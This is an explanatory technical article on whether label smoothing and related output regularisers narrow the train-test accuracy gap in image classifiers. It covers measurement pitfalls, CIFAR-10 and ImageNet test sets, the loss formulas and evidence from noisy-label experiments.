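# Do label smoothing and related output regularisers narrow the train-test gap in image classifiers?

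## What the train-test gap is and how it is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and picks the class it shows from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they usually score higher on those examples than on pictures they have not seen before. Many people credit label smoothing, a small change to the training procedure, with reducing this difference. Ordinary training pushes a network towards complete certainty about the labelled class, whereas label smoothing sets the target slightly below certainty and spreads the remainder evenly over all the classes. Label smoothing and a handful of related methods that act on the network's output are called output regularisers. Testing whether any of them narrows the difference requires measuring the network's scores on both the training examples and unseen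 pictures, and neither score is quite as simple to measure as it sounds.

### How a network learns and how people test it

A neural network contains adjustable values called weights, often millions of them. During training, the network takes in a batch of images and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class for every image. The softmax function turns each image's logits into probabilities that sum to one. A loss function then compares these probabilities with the label. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. The loss is 0 if that probability is 100%, and about 2.3 if it is 10%. The training algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss, then moves on to the next batch.

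An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. With batches of 128 images, an epoch over 50,000 images takes 391 weight updates. Training often lasts a hundred epochs or more, so the network is trained on every image many times.

Training accuracy is the percentage of training images for which the network's highest-scoring class is the labelled one. Test accuracy is the same percentage on images that took no part in training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test images the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The split is necessary because a large network can memorise the labels of its training images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the training images of a ten-class dataset random labels, so there was no real pattern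 to learn. Their network still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

Overfitting is a milder, more common version of this, in which the network fits its training images more closely than the wider population they came from. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses "regularization" for any technique that combats overfitting. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and dropout masks out randomly chosen units during training. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or recoloured ones. An output regulariser changes the loss to constrain the logits or the output probabilities, and does not directly affect the weights or the images.

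### The two datasets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. According to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), the dataset's makers drew candidates from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords, and paid students to pick out the ones that showed the intended class.

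The commonly used version of ImageNet comes from a 2012 competition and has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers never released. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that most papers therefore report accuracy on the validation images. "Test accuracy" on ImageNet normally means this validation accuracy.

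Both test sets are finite samples, so their scores carry some noise. At 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 the 95% confidence interval is about half a point either way, and at 78% on ImageNet it is about 0.4 points. This noise matters because the effects of output regularisers are often smaller than one point.

### The accuracy gap and its two parts

The accuracy gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. It can narrow because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean higher test accuracy. The numbers below are invented.

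| Case | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 98 | 90 | 8 |
| Regulariser A | 98 | 93 | 5 |
| Regulariser B | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Regulariser C | 90 | 87 | 3 |

Regulariser A gives the desired result because it narrows the gap and improves test accuracy. Regulariser B produces the same gap only by lowering training accuracy, with no improvement on the test set. Regulariser C has the smallest gap but the lowest test accuracy. Even a program that guesses at random among ten classes has no gap, since it scores 10% on both sets. The gap can also widen while the classifier improves. For example, if training accuracy rises from 98% to 100% and test accuracy from 90% to 91%, the gap grows from 8 to 9 percentage points.

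The goal is usually low error on new data rather than a small gap, and as Dive into Deep Learning points out, the gap matters only when it prevents this. The exception is a network at saturation, where training accuracy is about 100%. The gap then equals the test error, and as long as training accuracy stays at 100%, the gap can narrow only if the network classifies more new images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues provide a real case of each kind. They trained Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, with augmentation, dropout and weight decay all switched off, and got 99.53% on the training images and 59.80% on the test images. With all three switched on, the figures were 92.18% and 77.84%. The gap shrank from 39.73 to 14.34 points. Of that 25.39-point change, 18.04 points came from better test accuracy and 7.35 from worse training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with weight decay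 reached 100% training accuracy with or without random cropping. Cropping raised its test accuracy from 86.03% to 89.05%, and the whole narrowing came from the test side. (They did not vary label smoothing.)

Some papers use "gap" for a different quantity. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), for example, defines it as test loss minus training loss. This loss gap can move in the opposite direction from the accuracy gap. Suppose a network classifies a few more test images correctly, but the probability it gives the correct class on each remaining mistake falls from 10% to 0.1%. The loss on each of those mistakes rises from 2.3 to 6.9. Test accuracy is higher and the accuracy gap is narrower, but the loss gap may well be wider. Label smoothing complicates the comparison further because it gives the training loss a minimum above zero.

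### What distorts the measurement

Training accuracy is less reliable than test accuracy because it often comes from figures logged during training, while test accuracy normally comes from a separate run of the network over unaugmented images.

Augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring, makes training images harder to classify. A network might classify 92% of the augmented images correctly and 97% of the originals. If its test accuracy is 90%, its train-test gap is 2 points using the augmented images and 7 points using the originals. If training accuracy is measured on augmented images, their added difficulty can account for part of a fall in that accuracy like the 7.35 points above.

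Dropout has a similar effect, because a network makes more mistakes with some of its units masked. Keras switches dropout off for testing, and its documentation lists this as one reason why training loss is sometimes well above test loss. The other reason is that the reported training loss is a mean over all the batches of an epoch, including the early ones, when the network was worse. The test loss is computed with the network at the end of the epoch. Training accuracy averaged during the epoch has the same flaw.

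*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), a study of networks that learn a series of tasks, has an extreme version of this. It averages training accuracy from the first batch of each task, before the network has trained on that task. Test accuracy can therefore exceed training accuracy even when the network is behaving normally. The study also reports the gap as test minus training accuracy, so a −29.67 in its results is a gap of almost 30 points under the more usual definition, training minus test.

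The choice of epoch also affects the measurement. In the ImageNet runs of Zhang and colleagues, the network without regularisers finished at 59.80% test accuracy but reached 63.16% at its best epoch. With weight decay alone, the final figure was 67.18% and the best 72.57%. Comparing one method at its last epoch with another at its best could therefore create or hide a difference of about five points. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10. Picking the best epoch on the test set also inflates the score, and they note that a rigorous claim would need a second, untouched test set. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, avoided this problem by holding out 50,046 ImageNet training images and choosing the stopping point on those.

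Training accuracy is hardest to interpret when the network trains on mixed images. Some augmentation methods blend two pictures, say 70% cat and 30% dog, and blend the labels in the same proportion, so the image has no single correct label. A program can count the class with the larger share as correct, but that choice is nearly arbitrary when the blend is close to half and half, and a network that classifies every original image correctly will still score well under 100%. The difference between that score and test accuracy therefore has no clear meaning.

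An easy way to avoid these problems is to evaluate the network at one fixed epoch, with dropout off, on the unaugmented training and test images. A training accuracy reported without these details may be off by a few percentage points.

### Test images from a separate collection

The usual account of overfitting assumes that training and test images are random draws from the same population. When the test images are collected separately, accuracy may drop because they are harder or just different, and the train-test gap then includes both this drop and any overfitting.

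Recht and colleagues tested this by building a second test set for CIFAR-10. They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword in Tiny Images and took the 25 most common keywords per class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One author selected about 9,000 candidate images by following the original labelling instructions, and another removed the doubtful ones. They sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images in matching keyword proportions and removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

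Every network did worse on the new test set. In the 2019 follow-up by Recht and colleagues, the accuracy of a network with the widely used VGG design fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, and that of the best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Networks like these usually reach 100% training accuracy. If the VGG network did, its gap grew from about 7 points to about 15 with the same weights.

They considered three causes. Random sampling error is too small to explain the gap, at a little over one point either way. Years of tuning against the original test set could have inflated the old scores, but then the newer networks should have lost some of their lead on the new set. Instead their lead grew, with each point of accuracy on the old set corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new one. The remaining explanation is a difference in the images themselves. I think the decisive check for interpreting the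 gap was a reshuffle.

Researchers cut five new test sets out of the original training images, returned the old test images to the training pool and retrained a VGG network. It scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on all five, so accuracy held up when the test images came from the original collection.

It is hard to say how the new images differ from the old ones. A network trained to tell the two test sets apart reached at most 53.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both sets and were 0.8 points more accurate on the new ones. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half by at most half a point. Recht and colleagues' leading hypothesis for the drop in accuracy is a shift in the images, but they acknowledge that their test could not have detected tuning that lowered every network's accuracy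 on the new images by the same number of points. Either way, the drop is about eight points for common networks, and closer fitting to the training images does not explain it.

The original split has a smaller flaw in the other direction, which makes the standard CIFAR-10 gap slightly too small. About 800 of its 10,000 test images are near-copies of other CIFAR-10 images, and most networks get 99% to 100% of them right. Without them, a test accuracy of 93% would be about 92.4%.

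The choice of test set can also change how much a method seems to help. In the 2018 study, Cutout, an augmentation method that blanks out a square of each training image, raised one network's accuracy by 0.12 points on the original test set and by about 1.5 points on the new one. The second figure is rough because the new test set has only 2,000 images.

ImageNet's training images came from several search engines, while its validation images came almost entirely from the photo site Flickr. Some of the train-test gap on ImageNet may therefore reflect this difference in source. Measuring the gap with a holdout set taken from the training images would avoid that difference.

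### Three views of what output regularisers do

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) noted that label smoothing was common but mostly unexplained, and people still explain it in different ways. One view is that output regularisers keep the network from fully fitting its training labels, including the wrong ones. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) argues for this where some of the training labels are wrong. If it holds generally, training accuracy should tend to fall as test accuracy rises. Another view is that output regularisers reshape the learned features, the internal values from which the last layer computes the logits. Kornblith and colleagues found that every loss that beat plain cross-entropy on ImageNet also separated the classes more sharply in those features. Test accuracy could rise that way with no loss of training accuracy. A third view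 is that output regularisers matter little once a network has fitted its training set. Zhang and colleagues found that networks still classify new images well without weight decay, dropout or augmentation, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes this as a sign that good generalisation does not require regularisation. If the third view is right, neither training nor test accuracy should change much on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

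## How label smoothing and related output regularisers work

In ordinary training, the loss keeps falling as the logit of the labelled class grows relative to the other logits, even on images the network already classifies correctly. Most output regularisers limit that growth. The formulas below show how tight each limit is and which few regularisers set no limit.

### Why a hard label has no finite optimum

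For an image with logits z_1 to z_K over K classes, the softmax gives the probabilities

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here Σ_j means a sum over all the classes. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In its general form, cross-entropy allows any target distribution q:

H(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k

A hard label puts q at 1 for the labelled class y and at 0 for every other class, so only one term of the sum remains:

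−ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the labelled class leads every other class by the same logit difference d, this loss equals ln(1 + (K − 1) exp(−d)). With ten classes, it is 2.30 at a difference of 0, 0.06 at 5 and 0.0004 at 10. It approaches zero but never reaches it. Once a network classifies an image correctly, doubling all its logits lowers the loss further without changing the predicted class. A network with 100% training accuracy can therefore keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by assigning higher probabilities to the labelled classes.

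The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is p_k − q_k. For the labelled class under a hard label, this is p_y − 1, which is always negative, so gradient descent always pushes the labelled logit up, though more weakly as p_y approaches 1.

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* to address two problems with training a network to be fully certain about its labels. First, the network may overfit and fail to generalise. Second, it becomes slow to adapt, because the slope of the loss with respect to each logit always lies between −1 and 1. An image that the network gets wrong by a logit difference of 20 therefore produces hardly any more slope than one it gets wrong by 5, although it needs four times the correction. Both arguments are intuitive, and the paper's experiments do not test them separately.

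Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, trained a linear classifier, a model with a single layer of weights, on artificial data and plotted its logits at three points in training. The logits kept moving outwards with plain cross-entropy but clustered around a fixed value with a penalty on the logits. This clustering was looser for the test samples than for the training samples.

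### The target that label smoothing sets

Label smoothing mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution. With a mixing weight ε, the new target is

q′_k = (1 − ε) q_k + ε/K

The usual smoothing weight is 0.1. With 10 classes, the labelled class gets a target of 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. With 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001.

Szegedy and colleagues point out that label smoothing has the same average effect as random relabelling. In random relabelling, the training program might keep an image's label on 90% of passes and otherwise draw a new one at random from all the classes. With ten classes, the draw returns the original label one time in ten, so the label is wrong on 9% of passes. The average loss over many passes is exactly the smoothed loss, which label smoothing computes directly, without the noise of random draws.

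Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets. The best logit difference between the labelled class and any other class is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between their targets:

d = ln(q′_y / q′_k) = ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε)

With ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5. With 1,000 classes, the difference rises to ln 9001, or about 9.1, because the same 0.1 is divided among more classes. A larger weight reduces the difference. With ten classes, it falls from about 5.3 at a weight of 0.05 to about 2.4 at 0.5.

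The table compares the two losses for one image in a ten-class problem, with a smoothing weight of 0.1 and equal logits for the nine wrong classes.

| Logit difference | Probability of labelled class | Loss with hard label | Loss with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.51 | 91% | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 0.900 |
| 20 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 1.800 |

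The smoothed loss rises again once the logit difference exceeds 4.51, by 0.09 for each extra unit. At a difference of about 26, a correctly classified image has the same loss as one for which the model gives every class equal probability.

The output that minimises the label-smoothing loss still ranks the labelled class first by a wide margin. A network that produced this output for every training image would have 100% training accuracy, so the loss itself doesn't require lower training accuracy. If label smoothing does lower it, the cause must be how a real network, with limited weights and training time, fits the smoothed target.

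Real networks seem to come close to the target. In *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50-D on ImageNet twice, with and without label smoothing. ResNet-50-D is a version of the standard 50-layer network ResNet-50 that discards less information when it shrinks the image between stages. For each validation image, they subtracted the average of the other 999 logits from the largest logit. With label smoothing, the differences centred on the theoretical value of about 9.1 and included fewer extreme values than without it.

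Their version of label smoothing divides the 0.1 among only the 999 wrong classes, which gives ln 8991 instead of ln 9001, a difference of about 0.001. More importantly, averaging the other logits hides any variation among them, so the check cannot confirm that the wrong classes all have equal logits, as the formula requires. It does show that the target carries over to images outside the training set.

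### The floor under the training loss

With a hard label the lowest conceivable loss is zero. With label smoothing it is the entropy of the target distribution, a measure of how spread out that distribution is. For ten classes and a weight of 0.1 the floor is

−0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.50

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. For 1,000 classes it is about 1.01 nats. Beck and colleagues show that such a floor is a general result of adding a convex penalty on the logits, meaning one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. (They print the bound as the target logit, but it should be the loss at that logit.) The total loss reaches the floor only if every training image sits exactly at its target.

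Comparing loss gaps with and without smoothing is therefore misleading. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network without smoothing has a training loss of 0.01 and a test loss of 0.40, for a loss gap of 0.39. A second network, with smoothing, might have a training loss of 0.52 and a test loss of 0.35 against hard labels. Its loss gap is −0.17, but almost all of the change comes from the floor on the smoothed training loss rather than from reduced overfitting.

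Papers also scale the smoothed loss differently. Kornblith and colleagues divide it by 0.9 to keep the gradient for the labelled logit on the same scale as in ordinary training. This raises the minimum loss to about 0.56 nats for ten classes and 1.13 for 1,000.

Computing both losses with hard labels removes the floor, but smoothing can still shrink the loss gap without changing any predicted class. A network that exactly matches the smoothed target has a hard-label loss of −ln 0.91, or 0.094, on every training image, whereas a network trained without smoothing can get close to zero. This difference can shrink the loss gap by almost 0.1. The accuracy gap doesn't have this problem because it depends only on which logit is largest.

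### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Label smoothing is also equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty for straying from the uniform distribution. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(a‖b) = Σ_k a_k ln(a_k / b_k)

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and swapping a and b generally changes its value. Write u for the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K. Because cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the target, it splits in the same proportions as the mixture:

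H(q′, p) = (1 − ε) H(q, p) + ε H(u, p)

The last term contains the KL divergence, since H(u, p) = KL(u‖p) + ln K. Dropping the constant and dividing by 1 − ε leaves

H(q, p) + β KL(u‖p), with β = ε/(1 − ε)

At the usual weight of 0.1, β is about 0.11.

Szegedy and colleagues noted that the entropy of the prediction could serve as an alternative measure of distance from uniform, but did not try it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did. Their confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss:

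−ln p_y − β H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The confidence penalty subtracts β H(p) from the loss. This favours spread-out predictions, because the entropy H(p) is zero for a fully certain prediction and ln K for a uniform one. Since KL(p‖u) = ln K − H(p), where u is the uniform distribution, subtracting β H(p) is the same as adding β KL(p‖u), apart from a constant. Label smoothing uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(u‖p).

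Both divergences must enter the loss with a plus sign. Pereyra and colleagues describe label smoothing as "adding" the divergence, but their printed formula subtracts it, which must be a mistake. With ten classes, KL(u‖p) is about 6.7 when the labelled class's logit exceeds the others by 10, and about 15.7 when it exceeds them by 20. Subtracting the divergence would therefore reward ever larger logits even more strongly than a hard label does, and the loss would have no lower bound. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) prints both terms with a plus sign.

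Pereyra and colleagues also propose a variant that penalises a prediction only when its entropy falls below a threshold, so that the network can learn quickly at first and be restrained later. The printed formula has the same sign error, rewarding low entropy below the threshold, so its sign must also be reversed. In their early experiments the threshold sped up training but required one more setting, and they mostly used the version without a threshold.

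The direction of the divergence changes how the two methods treat unlikely classes. KL(u‖p) becomes infinite if any class gets a probability of zero, while KL(p‖u) never exceeds ln K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. For a wrong class with a probability of one in a million, label smoothing with ten classes pushes the logit up with a gradient of about 0.01. The confidence penalty's entropy term, at a β of 0.1, gives a gradient of only about 0.0000014, because its gradient is proportional to the probability of the class. The confidence penalty therefore has little effect on very unlikely classes, whereas label smoothing pulls every wrong class towards the same small probability.

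Meister and colleagues compared label smoothing with the confidence penalty in machine translation, where the classes are words. In models whose predictions had nearly equal entropy, 54% of words had a probability below about 0.00005 with the confidence penalty, compared with 38% with label smoothing.

The confidence penalty also has a finite optimum. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, the loss is lowest where p_y × d = 1/β. Pereyra and colleagues chose a β of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which puts the optimal logit difference at about 10 and the labelled class's probability at 99.96%. This is a much weaker limit than label smoothing's 4.5 and 91%. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that also has ten classes, they chose a β of 1.0, which puts the optimal difference at about 2.1 and the probability at only 48%. The penalty can therefore be slight or severe depending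 on β, so a comparison that omits β is not very informative.

### Penalties, normalisation and other losses

Kornblith and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with plain cross-entropy, label smoothing and seven other methods. The last layer of a network computes the logits z = Wx + b from the features x, which are the values in the penultimate layer. W is a matrix of weights with one row w_k per class, and b holds one constant, or bias, per class. In the table, CE(z) stands for cross-entropy with a hard label.

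| Method | Loss for one image | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty | CE(z) + β‖z‖² | Logits |
| Logit normalisation | CE(z / (τ‖z‖)) | Logits |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | −z_y + Σ_k ln(1 + exp(z_k)) | Logits |
| Squared error | (1/K) [κ(z_y − M)² + sum of z_k² over the wrong classes] | Logits |
| Cosine softmax | CE(s), where s_k = cos(w_k, x)/τ + b_k | Features and last-layer weights |
| Dropout on the penultimate layer | Average of CE(Wx̃ + b) over random versions x̃ of x | Features |
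| Extra L2 on the final layer | CE(z) + λ‖W‖² | Last-layer weights |

‖z‖² is the sum of the squared logits and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and the four methods marked "Logits" act strictly on outputs, because they depend only on the logits and the label. Cosine softmax, dropout and extra L2 act on the last layer, and extra L2 is a form of weight decay. Sigmoid cross-entropy and squared error replace the loss rather than add to it. Kornblith and colleagues draw no firm line between losses and regularisers, because every loss they tested raises the labelled logit and also restrains the logits in some way.

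The **logit penalty** is the most direct restraint, since it penalises large logits themselves. Adding the same number to every logit changes this penalty but not the softmax, so the logits also settle around an average of zero. With 1,000 classes and a β of 0.0006, one of the strengths Kornblith and colleagues tried, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the others by about 11.2, which gives that class a probability of about 98.7%. The minimum loss is about 0.09 nats, far below the 1.01 for label smoothing.

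Beck and colleagues treat label smoothing as a penalty on the logits, with ln Σ_k exp(z_k) minus the average logit in place of the squared length. When the differences between logits are large, this penalty grows linearly, while the squared length grows quadratically. They also contrast both penalties with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights. A logit penalty gives each image a separate loss with its own minimum, whereas a weight penalty ties all the images together because they share the same weights.

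**Logit normalisation** fixes the length of the logit vector instead of penalising it. The network can change only the vector's direction, and the temperature τ sets the length at 1/τ. At τ = 0.04, within the range that Kornblith and colleagues searched, the length is 25. With 1,000 classes, the labelled class's logit can then exceed all the others by about 25, which allows a probability within a few hundred-millionths of 100%. This cap on probability is much looser than label smoothing's target. A network gets near it only if it keeps the logits of the wrong classes almost equal, since any variation among them uses up part of the fixed length.

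**Cosine softmax** applies the same idea one step earlier. It scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the features and that class's weights, so the lengths of both do not affect the score. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so at a τ of 0.05 each score lies between −20 and 20 before the bias is added. In both methods, a higher temperature limits confidence more tightly.

**Sigmoid cross-entropy** treats the task as K separate yes-or-no questions, such as "is this a frog?". Each class gets its own probability, exp(z_k)/(1 + exp(z_k)), and these need not sum to one. The predicted class is still the one with the largest logit. This loss has no finite optimum because it keeps falling as the labelled logit rises and the other logits fall, so any gain in test accuracy cannot come from a finite target for the logits.

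Sigmoid cross-entropy needs careful initialisation. If all 1,000 logits started at zero, every class would have a probability of 50% and the loss would be about 693. Kornblith and colleagues instead initialise the biases at −ln K, where K is the number of classes, which puts each probability near 1/K and the loss near 8.

**Squared error** uses the logits directly, without converting them to probabilities. It penalises the squared distance of the labelled logit from a target M, and of every other logit from zero. Kornblith and colleagues set M to 60 and κ, the weight on the labelled logit's error, to 9, so that error counts nine times as much as an equal error on one wrong logit. The labelled logit's target is finite, as in label smoothing, and the loss penalises overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount. Unlike the label smoothing loss, squared error has a minimum of zero.

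**Dropout on the penultimate layer** keeps each feature with probability ρ and divides the kept features by ρ, so the average features and logits do not change. The average loss still rises, because losing a feature raises the loss by more than enlarging one lowers it.

Suppose there are two classes and the labelled class leads by 6, which gives a loss of 0.002 without dropout. If the whole lead comes from one feature and ρ is 0.7, dropout removes the lead on 30% of passes and the average loss is 0.21. If six features contribute 1 each, the average loss is 0.01. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread its evidence over many features, but it doesn't necessarily limit confidence. When Pereyra and colleagues plotted the probabilities of three small networks on held-out MNIST images, the values were close to 0 or 1 with dropout and more smoothly spread with label smoothing and with the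 confidence penalty.

**Extra L2 on the final layer** penalises large weights in W more strongly than the weight decay used in the rest of the network. Kornblith and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0004 to 0.001, against an ordinary weight decay of 0.00008. Smaller weights give smaller logits if the features stay the same size, but the features can grow to compensate. The networks in this comparison use batch normalisation, which standardises values across each batch and then multiplies them by learned scale factors. Kornblith and colleagues did not apply weight decay to those factors, so a network can shrink W and enlarge the features without changing the logits. They note that extra L2 does not explicitly restrict what such a network can learn, so any effect on accuracy must come from how it changes the course of training.

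## The view that output regularisers restrain overfitting

On this view, output regularisers limit the logits, so the network cannot become fully certain of its training labels and should overfit them less. *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (2023) argues for a different account but acknowledges that most earlier studies treat label smoothing as regularisation in this sense. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) still says that smoothing prevents overfitting by encouraging higher entropy, and *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists smoothing among methods for coping with imperfect labels. The evidence for this view is much better for datasets with wrong labels than for clean ones.

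### The argument from overconfidence

Szegedy and colleagues feared that training a network towards full certainty could cause overfitting. This could happen because a hard label sets the same target for a blurred, ambiguous picture as for a clear one. To become nearly certain about the blurred picture, the network may have to rely on details specific to it, which don't help classify other pictures.

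Pereyra and colleagues add that the probabilities a network assigns to the wrong classes are part of what it has learned. For an image of a BMW, a network that gives "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion is better than a network that does the reverse. They write that putting all the probability on one class is "often a symptom of overfitting". However, the example fits the confidence penalty better than label smoothing, because label smoothing pulls "Audi" and "carrot" towards the same probability.

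Even if overconfidence is a symptom of overfitting, reducing it may not reduce overfitting. Halving all the logits of a trained network makes it less confident without changing any predicted class. The argument therefore works only if limiting confidence during training changes what the network learns.

Pereyra and colleagues offer some evidence for this view. On MNIST, networks with label smoothing or the confidence penalty had smaller gradients than networks with dropout, and converged faster. They suggest that this is because a confident mistake produces a large gradient, so less confident networks need fewer large corrections. However, they trained the dropout networks with a learning rate 50 times smaller, which alone could explain the difference in speed.

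### Wrong labels

The argument becomes more precise when some training labels are wrong. Suppose a ten-class dataset contains a frog labelled "truck". The network also trains on thousands of correctly labelled frogs, so at first it ranks "frog" highest for this image. To fit the wrong label, it has to learn something specific to that image, which may cause mistakes on new frogs that resemble it.

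With label smoothing, the loss falls by less when a network switches its prediction to match an image's label. For an image labelled "truck", the loss with a hard label is about 10 if the logit for "frog" is 10 higher than every other class's, and almost zero if "truck" has that lead instead. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, the loss is lowest when "truck" leads by only 4.5, and switching a lead of that size from "frog" to "truck" lowers the loss by about 4.1.

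The reward for fitting correct labels also shrinks, because the loss treats all labels alike. The argument therefore also depends on correctly labelled frog images sharing features, so that learning from one helps with the rest. The network has to memorise wrong labels more or less one at a time, so a weaker reward should discourage this memorisation most.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, point out an equally plausible argument that smoothing might make label noise worse, because it has the same average effect as random relabelling. Label smoothing also adds a multiple of the loss averaged over all classes, whereas one standard remedy for noisy labels subtracts a multiple of it.

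The experiment used random labels for 20% of the training images and left the test labels unchanged. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

| Dataset and network | Smoothing weight | Test accuracy without smoothing (%) | Test accuracy with smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.1 | 80.44 | 83.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.1 | 77.98 | 80.98 |
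| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 0.1 | 57.06 | 60.70 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-v2-50 | 0.2 | 70.86 | 71.55 |

Smoothing helped in every case, but only slightly on ImageNet. There, a method that builds a model of the noise into the loss reached 73.35%, and a smoothing weight of 0.6 did slightly worse than no smoothing.

Lukasik and colleagues also split the CIFAR-100 training images into those with correct labels and those with wrong ones. Without smoothing, the network predicted the wrong label they had been given for 17.88% of the mislabelled images. A smoothing weight of 0.2 cut this to 8.32% and raised the share for which the network predicted the true class from 39.92% to 53.01%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images also rose, from 86.75% to 88.27%. This is good evidence that smoothing discourages the network from fitting wrong labels in particular.

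How much the accuracy gap narrows depends on whether training accuracy is measured against the labels the network was given or the true labels. At a weight of 0.1, training accuracy on the given labels barely moved, from about 73.0% to 72.8%, while test accuracy rose by 3.6 points, so the gap narrowed from 15.9 to 12.1 points. Against the true labels, training accuracy rose from 77.4% to 80.1%, and the gap narrowed by only 0.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from classifying both training and test images more accurately.

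They argue that smoothing works by shrinking the weights, much as weight decay does. In the simplest case, a linear model with squared error and centred data, a smoothing weight of 0.1 multiplies every weight by 0.9. That alone cannot improve accuracy, because it leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. They also flipped 5% of the labels in one class of a two-class problem with points in a plane. The wrong labels pulled the boundary towards that class, and either smoothing or an explicit penalty on the weights moved it back. Whether deep networks benefit for the same reason remains open.

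### How much smoothing for how much noise

If smoothing works by countering wrong labels, the best weight should depend on how many there are. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, by Blair Chen and colleagues, derives a simple rule. Suppose a fraction a of the training labels is correct, the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other classes, and the network matches its smoothed target exactly. If p is the target for the labelled class and K the number of classes, the average loss against the true labels is

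−a ln p − (1 − a) ln((1 − p)/(K − 1))

This loss is lowest at p = a, so the target should equal the share of correct labels. With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, the best target is 0.8, which corresponds to a smoothing weight of about 0.22 and gives a loss of 0.94, compared with 1.37 for a target of 0.99. A target of exactly 1 makes the loss infinite, because the network would give the true class zero probability on every mislabelled image.

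Chen and colleagues tested the rule with a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the noise and the target. The measured test losses closely matched the predictions. When they corrupted the test labels at the same rate, the results matched a second formula, which gives stronger smoothing. With two classes and 10% wrong labels, for example, the best target falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

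On MNIST, the target that gave the best test accuracy was well below the one that gave the lowest loss. Mild smoothing, with a target of 0.90 or 0.95, improved accuracy only when about 90% or more of the labels were correct. With more noise, it reduced accuracy by up to 8%. Chen and colleagues regard this mismatch between accuracy and loss as an open problem. This may be partly because smoothing has no effect on accuracy in their theory. A network that matches its target exactly ranks the given label first whether the target is 0.99 or 0.8, even if that label is wrong. The theory also uses the training images, with their true labels, as a stand-in for test images, which leaves out the ordinary train-test gap.

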